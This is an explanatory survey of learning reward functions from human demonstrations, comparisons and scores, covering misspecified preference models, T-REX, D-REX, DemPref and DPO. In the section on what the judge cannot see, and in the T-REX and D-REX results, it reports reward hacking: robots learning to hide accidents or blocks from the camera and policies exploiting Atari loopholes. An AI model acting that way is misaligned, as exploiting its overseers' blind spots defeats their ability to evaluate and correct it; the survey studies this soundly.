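*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the case where people judge by regret but the program assumes they judge by partial return. The program then learns the advantage of each action under the best policy and uses it as a reward. In the original room, every move on the wall route would earn 0, including the last move into the dock, while stepping onto the rug would earn −3.1 and waiting at the door −0.81.

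A robot trained on these numbers would still take the wall route, because they are the true rewards plus potential shaping when every action has a predictable result. But it can choose the wrong route if the room changes. Suppose the cupboard makes crossing the rug the best plan, and the learned function gives a reward of 0 to moves on the new squares, which appeared in none of the clips. The longer wall route then has no penalty, while stepping onto the rug still has a penalty of 3.1, so the robot goes the long way round. If the clips are equally long, a program that assumes partial return also can't detect a constant added to every reward, and such a constant can again make waiting at the door forever the best plan.

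### Changing the judges instead of the model

Researchers can also try to make people judge the way the program assumes. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested three ways of doing this with the delivery van.

Their first experiment displayed each clip's partial return or regret next to it, without telling people to use the number. About 40 people saw each version. Both displays moved people's answers significantly towards the matching preference model, and the learned reward functions improved too. This shows how easily the screen can influence a judgement, but the method isn't practical because calculating the displayed numbers requires already knowing the reward function.

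Next, the researchers trained ten people to calculate regret and another ten to calculate partial return. After training, both groups' judgments followed the assumed rule more closely. The reward functions learned under the regret account improved, but those learned under the partial-return account got worse. The researchers attribute the decline to limits on what partial returns can reveal about the reward.

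People trained to judge by partial return in the van game kept doing so in a spaceship game with different rewards. Training on regret had no significant effect in the spaceship game, perhaps because calculating regret while learning a new game was tiring. There was also less room for improvement, since untrained people already followed regret more closely than trained people followed partial return.

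The easiest change was to the wording of the question. The control group was asked "Which path do you prefer?", while other groups were asked about "better immediate outcomes" or "better decision-making". Each group had nine people, and the effects were small. Only the question about outcomes shifted answers significantly. In a version of the game with random tunnels, a question meant to make people consider where the van ended up in a clip instead moved their answers significantly towards regret. Researchers therefore need to test a question's wording before they rely on it.

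In all these experiments, the researchers gave people the reward function and could check the results against it. They could not do this with people's own tastes, and a display or training course might change what people say they want. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the accounts mostly coincide when people compare single answers from a language model, but expect the difference to matter more for long conversations and tasks.

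### Can behaviour separate goals from mistakes?

A demonstrator's behaviour depends on what the person wants and on how well the person pursues it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the second part the *planner*. It is a function $p$ that turns a reward function $R$ into a policy:

$$\pi = p(R)$$

We observe only the policy $\pi$, and for any reward function, some planner would turn it into that policy. An owner who always takes the wall route might dislike the rug and plan well, love the rug and plan so badly that they always do the opposite of what they want, or want nothing and walk that way out of habit. Moving the furniture helped narrow down the rug penalty when we knew the owner was rational, but it doesn't help here because each explanation can be extended to every room.

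Whatever policy the robot follows, some reward function that fits the behaviour would make its shortfall at least half the worst possible shortfall.

The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. They argue that three absurd explanations are close to the shortest possible:

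- The person wants nothing, and the planner simply contains the observed policy.
- The person gets a reward for each action in the observed policy, and the planner picks whatever earns the most immediately.
- The person gets a penalty for each of these actions, and the planner picks whatever earns the least.

Negating both the reward and the planner in any sensible explanation gives another explanation that produces the same behaviour. Its description is longer only by the two negations.

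Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones, which is the more disputed step. They point out that a full account of human biases needs a lot of detail, that people disagree about what is rational, and that nobody has yet found a simple theory.

These points show that the sensible explanation is complicated, but not that a shorter one exists. Any program that reproduces a person's behaviour will be long, and the shortest one might be the one that uses the person's actual goals and biases. An explanation based on habit would then have to contain that same program, plus a little more. Simplicity also seems to help physicists find the laws of nature, although the same argument seems to imply that it shouldn't, since we could replace those laws with a list of everything that ever happens.

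A defender of the argument can reply that physics may really work by simple laws acting on a starting state, while a brain may not contain a separate reward function and planner. If it doesn't, the shortest description of someone's behaviour could predict it perfectly without specifying what the person wants. I think this reply is reason enough not to base a robot's goals on simplicity alone, even though the original conjecture remains unproved.

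Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a program needs some assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. People seem to share such assumptions, because they often agree about each other's mistakes. Learning from labels also requires assumptions. An owner's statement "I took the wrong route" helps only if we assume that the owner is sincere and knows which route was right.

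### Mistakes that carry information

A program with an accurate model of how people err can learn from their mistakes. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated demonstrators with different biases, such as optimism, shortsightedness and an exaggerated sense of control. But when the program treated them as noisily rational, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored the demonstrations and kept its initial guess.

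But when the program had the correct model of the bias, it often learned more than it could have from a perfectly rational person. In small random environments with 64 possible reward functions, every type of bias improved inference at some setting, except a distorted perception of the size of gains and losses. For example, a rational driver might merge the same way whether or not they like speed, but a shortsighted driver who likes speed starts to overtake, which reveals the preference.

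Knowing the type of bias helped even when the program had its strength wrong. That is encouraging, but the demonstrators were simulated and each had a single, known bias. Real people have several biases at once, and their true rewards aren't known, so researchers can't check the program's results against them.

### How small errors change the inferred reward

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors in the model of the demonstrator are harmless. If the program assumes perfectly optimal behaviour, no departure from that assumption is safe. If it assumes noisily rational behaviour, it can still find the best policy as long as the person takes the best actions more often than any others, whatever the exact probabilities. It can rank all policies correctly only if the person follows the model's formula exactly, although the program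 can have the wrong $\beta$.

These results also require the right discount factor and dynamics. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) studied how far the learned reward can be from the true one when either is slightly wrong. They used a STARC distance, which runs from 0 to 1. However small the mistake, they could not guarantee a distance below 0.5, where the two rewards are almost unrelated.

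Potential shaping explains why. Suppose the owner discounts by 0.9 but the program assumes 0.91. A reward function that adds 910 for stepping onto the rug and subtracts 1,000 for stepping off fits the owner's behaviour, because under the program's discount factor the changes cancel:

$$910 - 0.91 \times 1000 = 0$$

With the owner's real factor, they leave a bonus of 910 − 900 = 10, which raises the rug route's return from 5 to 15, above the wall route's 8.1. A robot that plans with the real factor would cross the rug, although the owner never did.

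A method that favours small rewards would be unlikely to learn such numbers. The bonus would be only 0.1 with a potential of 10 instead of 1,000. Skalse and Abate's result concerns the worst reward function that fits, not a typical one. They suggest that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of the problem, provided the restriction doesn't exclude the true reward.

Errors in the observed behaviour can be just as damaging. If the wall route is better by 0.01, a noisily rational owner with $\beta = 1$ who chooses between the two routes takes it 50.25% of the time. An owner with the opposite preference takes it 49.75% of the time. An error of half a percentage point in measuring the owner's behaviour could therefore reverse the inferred preference. Skalse and Abate prove that, for any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, no limit on such errors guarantees a distance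 below 1. This owner hardly cares which route the robot takes, but a robot that always picks the higher return would take the worse route every time.

### Demonstrators who are still learning

People also change while a program observes them. A new subscriber to a film service may try several genres before discovering that they like thrillers. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies what a program can infer from such a person without observing the rewards they receive.

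If we assume only that the person's average shortfall per choice shrinks towards zero, the program can do nearly as well as the person by copying their latest choice in each situation. Its total shortfall exceeds the person's by at most a constant that depends on the number of situations. But no method is guaranteed to learn the size of the rewards. For example, a viewer who settles on thrillers may leave almost no evidence about whether they prefer comedies to horror films.

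The program can learn more if the viewer keeps making noisily rational choices while their estimates of the rewards approach the true values. In the simplest case, it counts the choices and finds rewards that would produce the same proportions. If the viewer has watched 60 thrillers, 30 comedies and 10 horror films, with $\beta = 1$ the estimated reward for a thriller is log(60/30) ≈ 0.69 higher than for a comedy, and the reward for a comedy is log(30/10) ≈ 1.10 higher than for a horror film. The viewer's early experiments distort the counts, but their influence fades as the viewer learns.

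This guarantee requires a known $\beta$ and a fixed total for the rewards. Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave open how well a program can match this viewer's best choice or eventual choice probabilities. The results are theorems, so we don't yet know how closely real learners fit either description.

### Disagreement and hidden context

Two careful judges can give opposite answers because they want different things. Suppose seven in ten members of a household slightly prefer the rug route, by 1 point of return, while the others prefer the wall route by 5. On average, the wall route is better by 0.8. But with $\beta = 1$, the larger group chooses the wall 27% of the time and the smaller group 99%, so the household chooses it in only 49% of all comparisons. A program that fits one reward function to the pooled answers would rate the rug route slightly higher.

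The program treats this disagreement as noise. It can also treat one owner's answers as noisy when they depend on something the clips don't show, such as whether the robot's wheels are muddy. If the owner minds the robot crossing the rug only when its wheels are muddy, the program learns a moderate penalty that is too low when the wheels are muddy and too high when they are clean.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe earlier studies in which people judging language models interpreted instructions such as "helpful" and "harmless" differently. Other studies found that people who thought they were training a system sometimes changed their answers to teach it a norm. Their answers may then describe how they think the system should behave rather than how they would choose for themselves. A reward function that mixes answers given for these two reasons may not represent anyone's wishes, even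 though neither reason is necessarily wrong.

### What the judge can't see

Sometimes the person judging the robot's behavior cannot see everything relevant. Suppose the camera shows the door and the dock but not the rug. Both routes end at the dock, so the owner prefers the faster one, which crosses the rug. Without the rug penalty, that route appears to return 9 and the other 8.1. With $\beta = 1$, the owner chooses the rug route 71% of the time, and the program infers a rug penalty of 0, although the owner's real penalty is 4. Collecting more answers through the same camera would make that estimate more certain without correcting it.

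The robot may also learn to exploit what the owner cannot see. The owner marks an attempt down after seeing the robot knock over a vase, but not if it happens out of view. A reward network that receives the robot's position can therefore learn not to penalize accidents behind the sofa. The simulated arm that hid its blocks from the camera exploited a similar weakness in a learned reward, and a person watching through the same camera would not have seen the blocks either.

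### The large box or the red box?

Even when a judge sees everything, their answers may not show which feature they preferred. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot arm that has to pick up a box large enough for toys. In every comparison, the large box is red and the small one is blue, so a reward network can predict all the answers from colour alone. If the colours are later swapped, the robot may pick the small box.

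Their method, ReCouPLe, asks for a reason as well as a choice, such as "because it picks up the large box". A language model turns the reason into a list of numbers $\psi$, which represents a direction. The reward network turns each clip into another list, $\phi$, and splits it into a part that points in the reason's direction and a remainder:

$$\phi_{\parallel} = \frac{\phi \cdot \psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_{\perp} = \phi - \phi_{\parallel}$$

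Each part contributes to the clip's reward. Suppose the preferred clip gets 3 from the part that matches the stated reason and 2 from the remainder, while the other clip gets 1 and 0. The preferred clip leads by 4, but half of that lead is unrelated to the stated reason. Training adjusts the network so that the matching part explains the choice. One version also pushes the two clips' remainders towards equality. A less strict version only encourages the matching part to differ more between the clips than the remainder does, which suits choices that may have several reasons.

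Hwang and colleagues trained reward networks on comparisons in which colour and size were correlated, then tested them with the colours swapped. They report that the networks were up to 1.5 times as accurate as other methods under such changes. Policies trained with the learned rewards did up to twice as well on new tasks, because a reason such as "avoids collisions" can apply to many tasks.

A stated reason doesn't remove the ambiguity completely. The network still has to learn which part of the image the word "large" refers to. If every large box in its training data is red, it could learn to associate redness with the direction for "large". Comparisons in which size and colour vary separately would address this more directly, and researchers could use the stated reasons to decide which comparisons to collect. People may also give a reason that sounds sensible but did not determine their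 choice.

### How to look for a wrong assumption

Many of these failures show up in the learned function, but a function can look reasonable and still be wrong. The checks below need some extra data or another round of fitting.

| Assumption | How its failure can show in the learned function | A check that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Judges add up the rewards in a clip | Good moves all earn about the same, and reaching the goal earns nothing special | Compare clips in which a good decision brings a low immediate reward |
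| The wording of the question doesn't matter | The fitted rewards differ between groups who saw different questions | Ask similar groups about the same clips in different words |
| Demonstrators make only random mistakes | A common mistake earns a high reward | Show demonstrators a route they didn't take and ask which they prefer |
| The discount factor and dynamics are right | Large rewards and penalties almost cancel along a route | Refit with slightly different values and see whether the best policy changes |
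| Demonstrators have finished learning | Options that people tried and abandoned still earn high rewards | Fit early and late demonstrations separately |
| One reward function fits every judge | Predictions are near 50% for pairs that individuals answer consistently | Repeat some pairs with the same judge and with others |
| Judges see everything that matters | Harmful actions earn more when they happen out of view | Have people judge some attempts again with a second camera or after inspecting the room |
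| The program has found the feature that people care about | Rankings reverse when an irrelevant feature changes | Vary one feature at a time, such as a box's colour but not its size |

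## Which works better on the same task, demonstrations or labels?

Results from different tasks can't show whether demonstrations or labels work better, because 900 comparisons may be plenty for a backflip but far too few for an Atari game. A fair test changes only the type of supervision. Board games come closest to allowing this, since a game record contains both demonstrations (the players' moves) and a label (the result).

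### One thousand Othello games, used two ways

Runarsson and Lucas (2014), in *Preference Learning for Move Prediction and Evaluation Function Approximation in Othello*, used 1,000 games from the French Othello league. They turned the moves into about 438,000 comparisons, each between the move played and another legal move in the same position. They also fitted evaluations to the results of the same games, using a form of temporal-difference learning that solves for the weights directly rather than in small steps. Both methods used the same two feature sets. The simple set had 192 weights, one for each possible state of each square, and the richer set had 6,561 weights for patterns of four to six squares.

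With the richer features, the evaluation function learned from moves predicted the human's choice 53% of the time in 1,000 new games, far more often than the one learned from game results. It had been trained to predict moves, so its playing strength is a better test. In a league of 17 evaluation functions, each used to search one move ahead, it beat every opponent head to head.

With the simple features, learning from comparisons and learning from game results both taught the program that corners are valuable, but only the comparisons reliably taught it to avoid the squares next to an empty corner. Playing on those squares lets the opponent take the corner. By the end of a game, though, whoever took the corner has often turned over the discs beside it too. Owning those squares is therefore correlated with winning, and a program trained on results can't easily learn that playing there early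 was a mistake.

The moves also contain much more information than the results. With about eight legal moves per position, each choice can supply up to three bits (one bit answers an evenly balanced yes-or-no question). A 60-move game can therefore supply up to 180 bits through its moves, but at most 1.6 through its result. Training on more games can make up for this. The league's other top player, which had learned from self-play and simulated evolution, lost to the move-trained evaluation by only 1,134.5 to 865.5. It did better than that evaluation against the weakest players, perhaps because it had seen more bad positions in training. Buro wanted blunders in his data so that training would include such positions.

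Buro objected that fitting moves can leave opening and late positions on different scales. This made no difference in this league because the players looked only one move ahead.

How a program learns from the moves also affects how well it plays. When Runarsson and Lucas labelled every chosen move "good" and every rejected one "bad", they got a weaker player. This labelling trains the program to score the best move in a lost position above a rejected move in a won one. A Bradley-Terry model was slightly better than their comparison method on the simple features but much worse on the patterns, partly because its fitting program accepted only yes-or-no features. The same restriction reduced the comparison method's accuracy from 49.4% to 44.5%, still 2 points above Bradley-Terry.

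### Doing better than the demonstrator

The Othello demonstrations came from good players. If the demonstrations are poor, a program that searches for a reward under which they are nearly optimal will learn to behave poorly. Ranking the demonstrations can prevent this.

Suppose the robot's owner struggles with the controls. In the worst attempt, the robot steps onto the rug twice and never reaches the dock. In the next, it steps onto the rug twice but reaches the dock, and in the best, it crosses the rug only once. A robot that matched the average of these attempts would still wander onto the rug. But a reward for reaching the dock and a penalty for stepping on the rug explain the ranking. Under that reward, the best route is the one by the wall, which the owner never demonstrated.

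A penalty for every move would explain the ranking equally well, because the best attempt was also the shortest. If the program learned that penalty, the robot would cross the rug, as the owner did. The program can improve on the demonstrations only if it finds a feature that explains why some are better, and if having more of that feature than the best attempt is still an improvement.

*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduces T-REX, a method based on this idea. T-REX cuts thousands of pairs of short clips from a dozen ranked attempts and treats the clip from the higher-ranked attempt as better. It then fits a reward network to these comparisons with the Bradley-Terry formula and trains a policy on the learned reward. In most of the Atari games, the clip from the better attempt never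 starts earlier in its game than the other clip, which encourages the network to reward progress.

The demonstrations came from partly trained programs. In the table, "true ranking" means the researchers ranked the demonstrations by game score, and "human ranking" means workers on Mechanical Turk compared the videos. The last two columns are for methods that only imitate the demonstrations. All the learned scores come from the best of three training runs.

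| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | T-REX, human ranking | Copying actions | Adversarial imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 3,457 | 568 | 356 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 253 | 13 | 0.3 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0.03 | 8 | 0.3 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2.5 | 2,167 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −13 | −21 | −21 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 66,082 | 150 | 0 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 655 | 0 | 0 |
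| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 1,005 | 88 | 370 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games when it used the true ranking, and in five when it used the human workers' ranking. The workers' majority judgments were correct for 59% to 88% of the pairs, depending on the game. Their ranking was least accurate for Enduro, where the policy scored almost nothing.

T-REX did badly on Hero, a maze game with several goals, and also on two other maze games, Montezuma's Revenge and Ms Pac-Man, when it learned from novice human players. In Pong, the learned reward favoured long games without a clear winner. In Q*bert, the learned reward predicted the scores of new attempts poorly, and the policy got its huge score from a repeatable trick, luring an enemy off the edge, that appeared in none of the demonstrations. So a high score doesn't prove that the program had inferred the demonstrator's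 goal.

Results with simulated robots also varied. The cheetah ran 143 units after learning from attempts that reached at most 90, compared with 199 when it was trained on the true reward. A four-legged robot moved only 7 units after learning from demonstrations that reached up to 55.

### Rankings without a judge

*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) introduced D-REX, a method that ranks attempts without a person. D-REX trains a policy to copy the demonstrations, then makes it act at random some of the time. The more random actions an attempt contains, the lower D-REX ranks it. Features that become rarer as random actions increase are probably good, while features that stay equally common probably don't matter.

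D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks. In the Cheetah task, it scored 973 against the demonstrator's 188. The exception was Pong, where it scored −9.5 against a best demonstration of 14. In Q*bert, it exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. An ordinary adversarial imitation method did better with the hopping robot (2,700 against 2,072), so ranking doesn't always improve on imitation.

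The same paper proves that a learned policy will outperform the demonstrations if

$$J^* - J_{\text{demo}} \;>\; \epsilon_\Phi + \frac{2\,\epsilon_r}{1-\gamma}$$

The left side measures how far the demonstrations fall short of the best possible return. On the right, $\epsilon_r$ is the largest error in the learned reward for any state, and $\epsilon_\Phi$ is the largest difference between the learned policy's feature expectations and those of the best policy. With a discount factor of 0.9, an error of 0.1 per state contributes 2 to the right side. The condition is easiest to meet when the demonstrator is poor, because there is more room for improvement.

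*Imitating the Imperfect* (2026), which proposes a rival method, objects that extra noise may not steadily worsen behaviour in more complex tasks. For example, a few random moves might help a cautious policy that always gets stuck in the same corner. The paper also warns that both T-REX and D-REX fix the reward before training the policy, so the policy can reach states that were missing from the reward function's training data.

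### Scoring attempts that nobody should copy

A program can learn a reward function from numerical scores even when none of the scored attempts is good. *Distance Minimization for Reward Learning from Scored Trajectories* (Burchfiel, Tomasi and Parr, 2016) tested this with random walks on a satellite image divided into 1,350 squares of road, grass, dirt, shrubs and trees. A program that treated these walks as demonstrations would learn nothing about which terrain the expert prefers. The program in the paper used the scores, fitting a reward for each kind of terrain so that the rewards along each walk added up to its score.

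The scores were computed from the true reward, with errors added. When the errors could be as large as the scores, nine scored walks were enough to learn a policy almost 80% as good as the best one. With 30 walks and only five possible scores, the policy exceeded 80% on average. Burchfiel and colleagues also proved that the policy's shortfall is at most twice the sum of the largest scoring error and the largest error of the fit. For example, if the scores are off by at most 1 and the fit by at most 0.5, the shortfall is at most 3. The proof requires the scored attempts to cover broad enough behaviour that the feature expectations of both the learned policy and the best one are mixtures of those of the attempts.

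They didn't run inverse reinforcement learning on the same problem, because they considered the two methods' requirements too different for a fair comparison. The experiment therefore shows that scores can work where demonstrations are useless, but not that scores are better where both are available. Scoring has a practical advantage when records already exist. El Asri, Piot and colleagues point out in *Score-based inverse reinforcement learning* that an expert can score the logs of a system already in use, whatever policy produced them.

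### Demonstrate first, then compare

Researchers can combine demonstrations and labels. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, first trained a policy on demonstrations, then refined it with a reward learned from comparisons. Brown and colleagues compared those results with T-REX's. The combined method used four to seven demonstrations and 3,400 comparisons computed from the true reward, and it beat its best demonstration in three of nine games. T-REX used 12 demonstrations, which take at most 66 comparisons to rank.

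That result is not a clear win for T-REX, because its demonstrations were on average 38 times worse, which made them much easier to beat. In the seven games in both studies, the combined method scored higher in four and T-REX in three. In Hero, the combined method scored 35,000 and T-REX scored 0. Good demonstrations can bring a policy to parts of a maze that it would rarely find by chance, whereas T-REX uses its demonstrations only to learn the reward.

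With real robots, each answer takes up someone's time, so the questions need to be chosen carefully. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) introduces DemPref for this purpose. DemPref first uses demonstrations and the model of noisily rational choice to estimate which reward weights are likely. It then generates pairs of attempts for the person to compare and updates the probabilities after each answer.

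In simulation, one demonstration and 10 comparisons gave as accurate a reward as 20 to 35 comparisons alone, depending on the task. On a robot-arm task that was hard to demonstrate well, three demonstrations gave a less accurate estimate than one, because the program assigned too much probability to the wrong reward weights.

The researchers then had 15 people teach a real robot arm to reach a target while keeping low and avoiding an obstacle. Each person trained it once with inverse reinforcement learning, using five demonstrations, and once with DemPref, using one demonstration and 15 comparisons. The researchers chose these amounts because they were about equally informative for a simulated user. Significantly more people thought the DemPref robot did the task better, and significantly more would choose DemPref again (p = 0.02 for both).

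Many participants had trouble steering the arm with a keyboard, a problem simulated users don't have. The demonstrations also made the program give the obstacle too much weight. When the researchers moved the obstacle closer to the robot, the arm trained by inverse reinforcement learning sometimes didn't move toward the target. This is good evidence that comparisons work better than demonstrations when the controls are awkward, but a better controller might have changed the result.

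*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) proves that asking for demonstrations first is at least as informative as asking for them last. A demonstration supplies the same information whenever it comes, but the program can choose better questions if it already has one. The proof assumes that the order doesn't affect the demonstration, but someone who has just watched 15 pairs of attempts might give a better demonstration.

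They also changed how the program chooses its questions. The expected information from a question is

$$H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}_w\big[H(\text{answer} \mid w)\big]$$

where $H$ measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is the program's uncertainty about the answer. The second is how unsure the person would be, averaged over the reward weights $w$ that the program considers possible. The older method looked only for answers that the program couldn't predict, so showing the same clip twice counted as an ideal question. In tests with real users, people found the new questions significantly easier to answer.

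Suppose an owner has $\beta = 0.5$ and is equally likely to have a rug penalty of 4 or 0. If we ask the owner to compare the wall and rug routes, the program's uncertainty about the answer is 0.97 bits. The owner's inconsistency accounts for 0.82 bits of that, so the answer gives only 0.15 bits of information about the penalty on average.

### When judging is simpler than producing

A related question for language models is whether to learn a reward at all. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model directly on the comparisons, making preferred answers more probable relative to rejected ones. The longer procedure, which fits a reward model first and then uses reinforcement learning, usually works better. This is odd because the reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it learned from.

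Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, first show that under ideal conditions the two procedures should give the same result. Suppose the reward for an answer $y$ is the logarithm of its probability under some language model $\pi$, and that fitting the comparisons has found the best such $\pi$. If reinforcement learning also gives a bonus for unpredictability, the best policy chooses each answer with a probability proportional to

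$$e^{r(y)} = e^{\log \pi(y)} = \pi(y)$$

This is the model the first step had already found. The argument requires perfect training and a reward model that can represent exactly the same functions as the policy.

To find out why practice differs, the researchers trained models from the open Pythia family to summarise posts. The direct and two-stage methods used the same comparisons, starting model and training algorithm. The researchers found evidence that several explanations could not fully account for the difference, including that the two-stage method stays closer to the original model or that a reward model can learn from a wider range of data. The best-supported explanation was that judging a summary is simpler than writing one.

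The robot's room shows how this could help. The owner's reward is two numbers, one for the dock and one for the rug, while a policy has to specify a move from every square for every arrangement of the furniture. A few comparisons can nearly determine the two numbers, and the program can then calculate a route for any arrangement. If the program fits the policy directly, it has to search among many policies that are consistent with the comparisons but serve no simple goal.

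Reward models are usually at least as large as the policies they train, so the simplicity must be in the function they learn, not the size of the network. Swamy and colleagues describe their explanation as the one with the least evidence against it, which seems right for controlled experiments on one task. The explanation implies that a separate reward model should help less when judging an answer is as hard as producing one, for example when a judge has to solve the problem to know whether the answer is right.

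Their analysis also covers methods that turn demonstrations into comparisons by treating each demonstrated answer as better than one of the model's own. In one version, the average update is the same as in plain imitation, so the comparisons added nothing. The rankings in T-REX, by contrast, contained a judgement that the demonstrations lacked.

### What a label costs

White and colleagues measured 8.7 comparisons a minute for short clips. At that rate, T-REX's 66 comparisons would take under eight minutes, though whole games take longer to watch. Brown and colleagues collected six answers for each pair to get usable rankings from strangers. In the DemPref study, the computer took about 45 seconds to generate each question, so people waited about 11 minutes in total for the 15 questions. Perhaps for this reason, they didn't rate DemPref as easier to use than demonstrating, although many had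 struggled with the controls.

A demonstration can supply more than the one-bit maximum of a comparison because, as Bıyık (2022) notes in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, it shows an action at every step. In the robot's room, however, with only three options, a demonstration is also worth about 0.15 bits. A demonstration can convey far more when a robot arm has many possible movements, if the person can steer it.

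The D-REX paper calculates that each random, error-free comparison halves the volume of reward weights that remain possible, so seven comparisons remove 99% of it. But removing that much volume can leave each weight almost as uncertain as before. With 100 weights, shrinking the range of every weight by only 4.5% also removes 99% of the volume.

Even a skilled demonstration can mislead. Bıyık and colleagues cite a study in which people wanted a self-driving car to drive more timidly than they did. Comparisons can correct this, but they take effort, so their program stops asking once the expected information from the best remaining question no longer justifies the effort of answering it. The designer has to decide how many bits of information justify a minute of someone's time.

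### Choosing a method

| Situation | Suitable method | Main assumption | What it recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can perform the task well, and the alternatives are known | Inverse reinforcement learning, or matching moves in a board game | The demonstrators choose nearly the best option | A reward that explains their behaviour, or an evaluation that ranks moves within a position |
| People can perform it, but clumsily | One demonstration followed by comparisons | The program has the right features, and the demonstration is roughly right | The relative weights of those features |
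| Poor attempts already exist, and people can rank them | T-REX | What distinguishes the better attempts stays good beyond the best of them | A reward that may lead to better behaviour than any attempt |
| People can only judge which attempt is better | Comparisons of short clips | Judges add up the rewards and make fewer mistakes when the difference is large | A reward, apart from its scale and, with equally long clips, a constant per move |
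| People can only judge, but can keep to a standard | Grades or scores for whole attempts | The standard stays the same, and numerical scores equal the sum of the rewards | An order of attempts from grades, or the size of the rewards from scores |
| People can only see the result, and attempts are cheap | Outcome labels from many varied attempts | Other attempts show which steps mattered | The chance of success under the policies that made the attempts |
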